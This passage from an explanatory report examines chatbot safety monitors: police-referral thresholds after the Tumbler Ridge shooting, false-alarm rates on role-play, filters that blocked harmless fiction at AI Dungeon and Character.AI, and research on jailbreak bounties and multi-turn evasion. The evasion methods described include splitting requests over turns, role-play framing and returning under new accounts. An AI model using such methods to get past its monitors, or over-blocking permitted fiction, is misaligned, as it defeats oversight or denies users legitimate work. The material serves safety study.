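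British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened a separate investigation in June 2026, after OpenAI failed to supply information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter. The commissioner ordered the company to produce the documents in September. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, including whether those replies could influence behaviour.

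### Canada's proposed rules

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers AI chatbots. According to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026), chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, and be transparent about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, such as when a user intends to hurt someone. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules.

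The government's summary lists a duty for companies to disclose their thresholds, but no duty to refer any particular case to the police. On that reading, OpenAI could have complied in June 2025 by publishing its "credible and imminent" test and applying it exactly as it did. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* also describes a requirement for crisis intervention protocols in cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. These protocols might include referral to the police.

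The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, and it needs approval from both the House and the Senate. Officials have said that passing it could take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. Counting from June 2026, the regulator would be in place around the end of 2028. Until then, Canada would mostly depend on OpenAI's promises, which include a direct point of contact for the Canadian police.

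### How readily companies should call the police

Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, called OpenAI's failure to report the account "an egregious human error". Many of the victims' families are suing OpenAI over that failure. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that Niki Sharma, British Columbia's departing attorney general, has asked her successors to continue the province's lawsuit and keep pressing for AI-related changes to the Criminal Code.

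OpenAI can read a user's chats and close the account, but it can't visit the user, find out whether there are guns in the house or talk to a doctor. The main argument for more referrals is that the police can do at least some of these things. A ban with no referral leaves a possibly dangerous person free to carry on elsewhere, as the second account showed. Whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting depends on what the police would have found and done.

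The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that the bill would lead platforms to suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026). Miller told reporters that the bill protects free expression well enough but that he was open to reasonable amendments. The association's objection is about removing speech, but the same reasoning applies to police referrals. A company that failed to report a future killer could face dozens of lawsuits, while if it needlessly reported a novelist, most of the harm would fall on the novelist. The company would therefore have good reason to refer doubtful cases.

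A needless referral could do harm. Someone writing a story about a school shooting from the killer's point of view might have to explain it to armed officers. Someone who wrote about violent thoughts because they frightened him might get a police visit when he needed a doctor. If users came to expect this, some of those who most need help would probably stop mentioning such thoughts, and the company would lose the warning signs it wanted to report. O'Leary describes referral as a balance between public safety and the privacy of users, most of whom use ChatGPT responsibly.

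Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, expects the bill's restrictions on children to push young users to smaller and riskier platforms. Strict reporting by the large companies could have a similar effect on adults, including the few who are dangerous.

The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody outside OpenAI has. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April statement discloses how many accounts OpenAI bans for violent content, how many of those it refers to the police, or how many referrals turn out to concern fiction or distress. Tumbler Ridge is strong evidence that the old threshold could miss a killer. But if OpenAI banned thousands of similar accounts whose owners hurt nobody, a lower threshold would send the police to many harmless people for each attack it might prevent. Publishing thresholds, as the bill proposes, would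 help only if companies also published how often they used them and how often they were wrong.

### Alerts to parents

A company can also contact someone other than the police. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, and it may notify them when its software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert gives parents only the information they need to support the teenager, and they can't read the chats. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to be notified too. When a teenager's violent story might be a sign of distress, alerting a parent is a much milder step than calling the police.

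Linked accounts work only if the alert reaches the parent. On 6 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American online safety campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT for Teens. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* gives the main figures. The researchers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. They created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. None of these accounts produced an alert in sessions of up to an hour. Wider testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with longer conversation histories.

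Tom Siegel, who led the tests, told KJZZ that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. He gives no example of a detective story or other innocent game, so it's unclear from the tests how much the ban on role-play covers. He found ChatGPT's replies in crisis situations shorter and better than before, but it failed to direct users to crisis services in more than a quarter of the cases where the researchers thought it should.

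OpenAI said it had serious concerns about the method, especially for the alerts. A new link between a parent's and a teenager's account takes three hours to become active, and the company said the researchers hadn't waited long enough. Siegel replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts, so the delay could explain only some of the missing ones. The hour-long sessions may also have been too short to distinguish a slow alert from a missing one, because a person may have to review a case before OpenAI notifies the parents.

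The test covered self-harm and eating disorders, so it is weak evidence of how often a parent would hear of a planned attack. The researchers also found a problem that affects alerts of every kind. They registered some accounts to 19-year-olds, then mentioned middle school, lockers and summer camp over several days. OpenAI's age-prediction system didn't move any of these accounts to the teen version, even when the user claimed to be 13. A real 13-year-old with such an account could still role-play with ChatGPT.

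## False alarms and what they cost

Almost all role-play is harmless, so even a monitor that rarely flags harmless conversations can be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Each false alarm may interrupt a user's story, get their account closed or lead to a stranger reading their private fiction.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90%. The monitor catches 90 of the 100. If *π* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

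precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47.4% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, about one in every 112 flags would be a real case. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours, compared with 49 hours at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

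The detector from Hu and colleagues had a precision of 95.9% on its test set, but its precision would fall to 0.3% on a million conversations of which 100 were harmful. With the same recall (92.1%) and false-positive rate (2.8%), it would flag 92 harmful conversations and about 28,000 harmless ones.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose it clears 95% of the 10,000 false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones. That leaves 500 false flags and 81 real ones, which raises precision from 0.9% to about 14%. With crime fiction, the mistakes probably aren't independent, because the burglars and alarms that triggered the first classifier can also trigger the second.

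An average false-positive rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. If 1% of conversations are crime fiction, and a monitor flags 5% of those and no other harmless conversation, its overall false-positive rate is only about 0.05%. Anthropic's final weapons safeguard flagged 0.05% of live queries. A monitor with that overall rate could still flag one crime story in twenty.

### Long stories get more chances to fail

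Many monitors check a conversation after every turn, and one flag is enough to stop it. If the chance of a false alarm on each turn is *q* and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Length of a harmless chat | Chance of at least one false alarm, with *q* = 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 5 turns | 2.5% |
| 40 turns | 18.2% |
| 100 turns | 39.4% |
| 200 turns | 63.3% |

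To keep the risk of a false alarm in a 40-turn story down to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one turn in 4,000.

False alarms within the same story aren't really independent. A monitor that wrongly flags a character in the second turn will probably flag her again in the third, while it may never flag anything in a story about a bakery. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of turns in 40-turn stories, and no story has more than one false alarm, 20% of stories will have one. If the same false alarms instead fill every turn of some stories and never occur in the others, only 0.5% of stories will be affected. The true figure for a given monitor could be anywhere between the two. Clustering means fewer users get a false alarm, but the same few writers would be interrupted repeatedly.

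Heavy users notice even a low false-alarm rate. Character.AI says its users spend an average of 75 minutes a day in the app, according to NZ Herald. If someone sent 100 messages in that time, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per message would interrupt them once every two days on average, and a rate of 0.05% once every 20 days.

### Whether earlier messages reduce false alarms

Including the earlier turns might help a monitor correctly classify a threat as a character's line, but it also adds text that the monitor could misclassify. Two studies of detectors that process only the user's messages reached nearly opposite conclusions.

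In the test by Qiu and Li, reading the conversation history cut the detector's false-positive rate from 51% to 22%. On the easier task of scoring each request once, as a single complete prompt, the same detector flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The rate was higher in conversations partly because checking every turn gave the detector several chances to make a mistake. The study's second classifier flagged every harmless conversation when checking turn by turn, but only 10.7% of the harmless complete prompts.

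Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found that a different kind of detector did better with less history. Their detector uses a method called GradSafe, which adds the word "Sure" after the user's text, as if the chatbot were about to comply, and computes the gradient. This is the list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make "Sure" a more likely reply. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so the score for a text *x* is

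*S*(*x*) = cos(∇*L*(*x*, "Sure"), *g*)

Here *L* is the model's loss on that reply, ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the parameters that matter most for safety, and *g* is the average gradient from a set of known harmful prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The researchers applied this score to windows of one or more consecutive user messages and gave each conversation its highest window score. They tested it on 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks and 2,000 ordinary WildChat conversations of similar length.

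| Messages scored together | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 50.8% |
| Two | 0.79 | 42.3% |
| Three | 0.76 | 40.0% |
| All | 0.74 | 32.0% |

Sheta and colleagues attribute the advantage of short windows to dilution, in which each harmless message pulls the gradient away from the harmful direction. Short windows also did better in conversations with seven or more user messages, where context might seem most useful. Using all the messages worked better than using one on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, but the AUROC was only 0.59 with all of them and 0.56 with one, so this result is weak evidence of how a working detector would behave.

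The two results are compatible. Qiu and Li trained their detector on complete prompts from the same collection as the test conversations, and a conversation history looks increasingly like a complete prompt as it grows. GradSafe compares every input with a direction computed from single prompts, and nobody had trained it to separate relevant messages from irrelevant ones. Kuo and colleagues found a similar difference between a model that was only given the dialogue and one trained to judge it.

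The harmless conversations differed too. Many of Qiu and Li's used alarming words innocently, as role-play often does, and "shoot him" is much less worrying after three scenes of a western. But earlier turns can also make an honest writer look suspicious. In the heist, the request for Marta's list looks worse if the monitor's input includes the earlier mention of the real shop, even if the user named it only to please local readers. Neither detector had the chatbot's replies, so neither could check whether Marta had revealed anything.

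### The harmless half of the test

The choice of harmless conversations affected Sheta and colleagues' results far more than the window size did. They also tested the detector on 183 harmless conversations a language model had written about topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies. With three-message windows, the AUROC was 0.98, and the best threshold flagged 8.7% of these conversations. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations.

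The extra chances in longer conversations don't explain this jump. When the detector scored each conversation once, using all its messages, the false-positive rate still rose from 15.3% to 90.7%. Real users write about upsetting subjects, paste in odd formatting and play characters, while the synthetic conversations were short, polished and calm. The WildChat sample also contained some jailbreak templates, which the researchers left in as part of real traffic, so a few of the "false" alarms may have been correct, though probably too few to account for such a high rate.

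Sheta and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks and tested the detector on the 149 that succeeded. With three-message windows, the AUROC was 0.31, meaning the detector usually scored an ordinary WildChat conversation as more suspicious than a successful attack. Lowering the threshold to catch those attacks would therefore flag most ordinary conversations first.

The threshold can matter just as much when the harmless conversations stay the same. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed about people and organisations, and whether the chatbot is refusing less often. One version adds these signals with fixed weights, another combines them with a small neural network, and a third trains that network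 to ignore the type of attack.

The researchers ran these versions on ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by ChatGPT users. Each test used about 1,000 conversations, except the first, which used 120. Most of the thresholds came from the researchers' own benchmark of artificial attacks and harmless look-alikes, which has an original and a paraphrased form.

| Version | Where the threshold came from | Threshold | Harmless chats flagged |
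|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | A separate collection of attacks | 0.018 | 100% |
| Fixed weights | Paraphrased benchmark, three attack types | 0.643 | 0% |
| Network | Paraphrased benchmark, three attack types | 0.643 | 20% |
| Network | Paraphrased benchmark, five attack types | 0.509 | 80% |
| Network trained to ignore attack type | Original benchmark, three attack types | 0.667 | 60% |
| Network trained to ignore attack type | Paraphrased benchmark, three attack types | 0.697 | 0% |
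| Network trained to ignore attack type | Paraphrased benchmark, five attack types | 0.476 | 100% |
| Network trained to ignore attack type | The ShareGPT chats themselves | 0.492 | 0% |

The last two rows describe the same network. Moving its threshold by 0.016 took it from flagging every harmless chat to flagging none, because all the ShareGPT chats scored within that range. A small change in how people write could push many scores across the threshold.

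Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik recommend the setting in the last row, which they report caught every attack in their benchmark. Some of their figures are inconsistent. They give a recall of 90% for the lower threshold and 100% for the higher one, but raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. The 90% may be the target they set on other data rather than a measurement. They also give 60% for the fifth row in a table but 0% in the text.

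The 0% in the last row may understate the true false-alarm rate, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same chats. Even if 1,000 new chats produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a service with a million conversations would have about 3,000 false flags. The researchers had also removed chats containing unsafe keywords, which probably excluded much of the crime fiction.

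Two of the monitor's signals might cause false alarms on stories. In a test on three-turn conversations, the fixed-weight version nearly always scored ordinary chats above attacks, because people changed the subject and the monitor counted this as drift. A role-play that moves from the burglars' kitchen to the police station would drift too. In the original benchmark, harmless conversations about historical figures such as Marie Curie usually scored above attempts to gather private information, because the harmless ones named more people and places. A novelist's conversation might score high for the same reason if every character has a full name, an employer and a home town.

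One part of the benchmark comes fairly close to role-play. In 200 conversations, the user leads the chatbot into an unrestricted character and then asks for something harmful. In another 200, the user sets up the same character but makes only creative requests. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.86 on these conversations, its lowest score among the five attack types. All 400 come from templates that a language model paraphrased, so they may lack much of the variety of real stories.

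A test for false alarms on crime fiction would need harmless stories at least as long and dark as the ones people write, including some with real streets and competent burglars. None of these three studies has such a set. The 15.1% that Pratap and colleagues measured doesn't replace such a test, because it came from failed attacks.

### AI Dungeon's filter in 2021

The best-documented dispute over false alarms in interactive fiction began in 2021 with AI Dungeon, a text game in which the player types what a character does and a language model continues the story. The game ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time, as Utah Business describes. A monitoring system detected that some players' words were leading the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and OpenAI asked Latitude, the company behind the game, to act immediately.

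Latitude switched on a test filter on 26 April without telling players in advance. According to a Wired report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, some players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. The filter seems to have reacted to the age without checking what it described, and a classifier using the rest of the sentence should have avoided that mistake.

In *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, says it could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. It built its own, which it admits was rushed and poorly executed. Even players who understood the rules had trouble writing stories. The first version could also ban players automatically, and it banned some by mistake, so a false alarm could lock a player out of the whole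 game instead of blocking one scene.

Human review might have caught the wrongful bans, but many players objected to that too. Vice reported that Latitude told players it reviewed flagged content to improve its model, enforce its rules and comply with the law. Adults who wrote explicit stories about adults now had to expect that an employee might read their stories because of a filter's mistake, and they lost privacy even if the reviewer cleared the story.

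In May, about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. The game's developer traced them to a contractor working for Taskup, a company that OpenAI's data-labelling supplier had hired. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Better labels are one of the main ways to reduce false alarms, but here the labelling exposed players' private fiction.

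By August, Latitude and OpenAI had agreed on a new approach meant to produce fewer incorrect flags. Text that triggered OpenAI's filter would no longer block a player from continuing, according to Techdirt.

AI Dungeon's developer later went much further, promising in its guidebook never to moderate unpublished single-player stories, ban players over them or have people review them. The model is still restricted from producing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. The system writes several possible replies to each input, so if the filter rejects one, the player can get another without noticing. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, three replies would all be wrongly rejected only once in 8,000 inputs. In practice, this would happen more often because the replies all continue the same scene.

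With this design, most false alarms barely affect the player. It would suit the heist well, because the system could discard a draft containing Marta's list and deliver one in which she only talks about the job. But the published limits don't mention burglary, so the filter would presumably pass the list, and no reviewer would see it afterwards.

### Character.AI loosens its filter

Character.AI had a similar argument with its users. In an earlier 404 Media report, a 28-year-old user who noticed a change in her characters said she wasn't necessarily looking for racy content but appreciated darker themes in her role-plays. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, wrote in his first note to users that the app too often filtered "things that are perfectly harmless", and promised to make the filter "less overbearing" within 60 days. People Matters' *Character.AI names Karandeep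 Anand as CEO* reprints the note in full.

Anand told CNN (2025) that the filter might, for example, censor a mention of blood in vampire fan fiction. He wanted the model to understand context better while still keeping users safe. Later that summer he wrote that the company had adjusted its filters because users "hate false positives" and didn't want the filters to interfere with fiction.

Soon afterwards, two online safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a test that found the opposite failure. According to a Washington Post report carried by NZ Herald, researchers used accounts registered to 13- to 15-year-olds to talk to 50 of the app's chatbots. Inappropriate content, including sex, self-harm and drugs, came up every five minutes on average. In some chats the researchers pushed the limits, while in others a chatbot made sexual advances unprompted. The filter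 blocked one coded reference to self-harm but let another through when the researcher used different slang.

The complaints and the test suggest that Character.AI's filter was producing both false alarms and misses. Moving the threshold can't fix both, so a company in that position needs a better classifier or different rules for different users. The test doesn't establish that Character.AI had loosened its filter too much, because the groups didn't compare results from before and after the change. Character.AI also said that the accounts should have been using its model for under-18s, which filters sensitive content more strictly, and that the testing didn't reflect typical behaviour.

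In October 2025 Character.AI decided to end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new age-checking system (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In principle, a service with only adults can tolerate darker fiction and set a higher threshold for flagging it. But adults kept complaining, and 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a later revolt over new content restrictions, advertisements, usage limits, age checks and the loss of popular models.

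Complaints are a poor measure of a false-positive rate, because people whose stories run smoothly rarely write in, and angry users may blame the filter for other changes. A company could get a much better estimate by having people read a random sample of flagged stories and count how many were harmless. That would mean more staff reading private fiction, which AI Dungeon's players objected to, so the company should ask writers for permission first. Those who agreed might write tamer stories than those who refused, which would make the estimate too low.

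## How monitors are evaded and how much effort it takes

Some users try to get past monitors, and they can learn from each failed attempt. They can spread a harmful request over many turns, hide its meaning from a monitor that checks only one side of the conversation, or return under a new account after a ban. Monitoring whole conversations, including the replies, and linking accounts make these tactics harder but not impossible. Developers and outside testers therefore try to measure how much skill, time and money it takes to beat a safeguard.

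### Eight questions and a bounty

One way to measure how hard a monitor is to evade is red-teaming, in which people try to break a safeguard to test it. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers access to a protected chatbot and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that it should refuse to answer. They offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight.

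The researchers also put the questions to a model without safeguards. Language models then wrote a rubric for each question, listing the points a detailed answer should contain, and graded the testers' answers against it. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. A method that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". The main measure of robustness was the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

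This measures how hard it is to find a reusable method. A safeguard could fail on five of the eight questions and still have no high-risk vulnerability on record. That standard may be reasonable for weapons programmes, which need answers to many questions, but Marta's user needs only one list.

The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of effort. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, so they probably automated many of them. Software that sends thousands of slight variations lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per attempt, even if the safeguard is no stronger.

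### Results for four systems

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in this way. The table gives rates per million attempts because the rates per thousand are tiny. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts, assuming attempts are independent.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
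| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rate falls from the first system to the last, but all four ranges overlap. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, and their 14 combined vulnerabilities fell at random across all the attempts, the last system would have one or none about 15% of the time. There is stronger evidence that the three newer systems, which all judge the reply in its context, are harder to break as a group than the oldest. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 4% of the time if they were no better than the oldest system. The counts give moderate support to the newer design, but there are too few vulnerabilities to rank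 the three systems that use it.

Even this calculation is somewhat generous, because one tester's attempts are often variations on the same idea and so aren't independent. The researchers also changed the rules for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, and paid more for universal methods and less for partial ones. The samples should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but the lower rewards for partial methods could have had the opposite effect, because a method that worked on six questions still counted as a vulnerability but earned less.

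The testers reported how long each method took to develop. Of the 13 methods that beat the oldest system, four worked on all eight questions, and those four took 27 hours on average. The only method that worked on all eight against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the one in the final system took 30. With so few cases, one unusually fast or slow tester can change the average a lot.

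No tester in the bounty programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the cascade. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that nobody claims in full therefore shows only that its testers failed with the time and tools they had. The same caution applies to the final system, which testers attacked the fewest times.

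### Evasion can make the answers worse

A chatbot has a harder task when it must piece together a scattered request and disguise its answer. To measure the effect, Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, under two such attacks.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% |
| First attack | 32.3% |
| Second attack | 49% |

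Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get about 25% right. The model lost about 85% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. Someone trying to make a weapon might get past the classifier but receive instructions with serious mistakes, and might not know enough to notice.

The loss of accuracy varies widely between attacks, and the researchers expect attackers to find new ones that do less damage to the model's abilities. Role-play may already be one of these. Marta speaks in ordinary sentences, so the chatbot doesn't have to decode or disguise anything, and planning a burglary takes much less expertise than the science test does. The loss of accuracy probably protects much better against attacks that garble the text than against a well-written story. The researchers didn't test a role-play attack, so its effect on accuracy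 is unknown.

### Harm split into ordinary steps

Splitting a harmful task into parts may take the user very little effort, since each part can be an ordinary request. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guard models recognise such tasks. Its benchmark contains 2,653 tasks for AI agents that operate a computer. Each task breaks a harmful goal, such as stealing data or deleting files, into steps that look like routine work.

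The researchers gave four guard models the first step of each task, then the first two steps, and so on. The table shows the share of tasks each model flagged as unsafe.

| Guard model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.11% | 11.61% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.30% | 5.28% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.36% | 3.58% | 9.52% | 15.30% |
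| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.87% | 3.51% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

The low figures in the first column aren't really failures, because the researchers designed each step to look legitimate on its own. A model that flagged many first steps would probably also flag a lot of honest work. The last column is more worrying, because the best guard model missed nearly three quarters of the tasks even when given every step. On the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, the same model flagged 34.95% after four steps.

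Size made almost no difference within the Qwen3Guard family, although the largest model has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Feng and colleagues think the training data is the problem, which fits Kuo and colleagues' earlier finding that a guard model benefits little from reading dialogues unless it was trained on dialogues. Pratap and colleagues' audit found a similar weakness in a different kind of monitor, a running score that caught 12% of successful split-up requests.

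The guard models read only the task descriptions, not what the agent did. A monitor that also followed the agent's actions might do better, since harm that is hard to see in a list of chores may become obvious when the agent starts deleting files. The benchmark also has no harmless tasks, so it can't measure how many false alarms came with the 27%.

These agent tasks contain none of the characters or scenery that might distract or alert a monitor in role-play. The heist has the same basic structure, though, so a guard model that can't connect routine computer chores may also fail to connect the heist's six messages.

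### Hours for weapons, minutes for other harms

Expert time is easier to interpret than a rate per attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

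According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report covers two years of testing by the institute, a government body. By the time the report came out in December 2025, the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

The seven-hour figure applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful categories. Companies put most of their effort into a few dangers, and some of their monitors cover nothing else. The institute adds that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without hindering honest users. Burglary has many harmless uses in fiction, so getting Marta's list would probably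 take closer to 10 minutes than seven hours.

More capable chatbots aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. In data from a public competition, the institute found that models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance. It attributes a safeguard's strength mostly to the work a company puts into building and testing it.

The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack. Its experts may also have help that no user gets. In one joint project, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. But a novice doesn't have to develop an attack if someone else has published one that works.

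In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could reduce the expert time needed to find them. Its experts also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

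FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measures the effort of an attack in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its test of four leading models under identical conditions. For each model, FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, all built from publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results.

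| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

The last two costs are uncertain because, even after 1,500 failures, the true success rate for attacks like these could be as high as about 0.2%, or one in 500. At that rate, if the whole search cost $14,200, finding a successful attack would cost about $4,700 on average. The gap between the models is still very large. FAR.AI calls its test a floor because it uses only basic attacks that other developers already defend against.

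The gap also limits what one company can achieve on its own. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can take it to another. Marta's user could do this in minutes, without disguising the request any better. Open-weight models are even harder to protect, because whoever runs one can switch off the monitor.

### Retraining on new attacks

A guard model trained on a fixed set of attacks falls behind as people invent new ones. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrains its guard model in repeated rounds. In each round, software disguises the training prompts in new ways and looks for versions that the current model gets wrong. The model then trains on those versions, and the next round tests the updated model.

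The software disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, which gives the model hard negatives to learn from. If *x* is the original prompt, *x̃* its disguised version and *y* the correct label for both, the training loss for guard model *G* is

*L* = ℓ(*G*(*x̃*), *y*) + *λ* ℓ(*G*(*x*), *y*)

As before, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The second term, with *λ* set to 1, keeps the model from getting worse at judging plain prompts while it learns about disguised ones. In the heist example, a request for a real burglary plan should be labeled "harmful" and a request for the crew's dinner recipe "harmless", with or without Marta.

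Qi and colleagues tested the method on families of attack they had held out of training. Retraining the guard model cut these attacks' success rate from 54% against an early version to 26% against the final one. The rate fell only to 38% when the training attacks didn't adapt to the model's current weaknesses, and only to 49% when they used a fixed set of strategies.

The disguised harmless prompts had a large effect on false alarms. The table shows how many harmless prompts the guard model let through on two test sets, one of everyday practical questions and one of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

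| Training data | Everyday questions passed | Harmful-looking requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The two weaker versions caught more harmful prompts than the full version, so a test made only of attacks would have ranked them higher. An operator that retrained on every new attack without adding harmless stories could keep improving its results on such a test while blocking more novelists. Even the full version blocked a fifth of the harmless requests that looked harmful.

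The guard model reads one prompt at a time, so it wouldn't connect the sixth message of the heist with the real shop mentioned in the third. The same training loop could in principle work with whole dialogues, if someone produced harmless ones as long and as dark as the attacks.

### Several layers and the cost of being caught

Operators also layer safeguards, so an attack has to get past all of them. Besides using refusals and classifiers, OpenAI checks conversations for misuse afterwards. In its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If classifiers were to miss a fifth of the requests each model failed to refuse, about 8% of attacks would get past both safeguards with Sol and 1.7% with Astra.

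The protection would be weaker if the layers tended to make the same mistakes, as two checks may well do with crime fiction. An operator can look for shared weaknesses by running its own attacks against the whole system. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It has continued testing since then.

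Action against accounts makes evasion harder on a live service, but a bounty programme largely leaves this obstacle out because its testers can fail thousands of times. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. Their final system flagged about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so the testers' refusal rates were at least 100 times as high, which would make such accounts easy to spot on a live service.

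If a company closed any account after 20 refusals, an attacker who was refused 5% of the time could make about 400 attempts per account. Testers of the final system averaged 114 attempts an hour, so the 30 hours spent finding its one serious vulnerability would amount to about 3,400 attempts and use up nine accounts. That would inconvenience a determined attacker but probably not stop them, unless the company could recognise returning users, which OpenAI failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. The limit also wouldn't stop people who copied a method that already worked, since they would trigger few refusals. To stop them, the company has to find the method and fix the weakness, and a bounty can help by giving whoever discovers the method a reason to report it.

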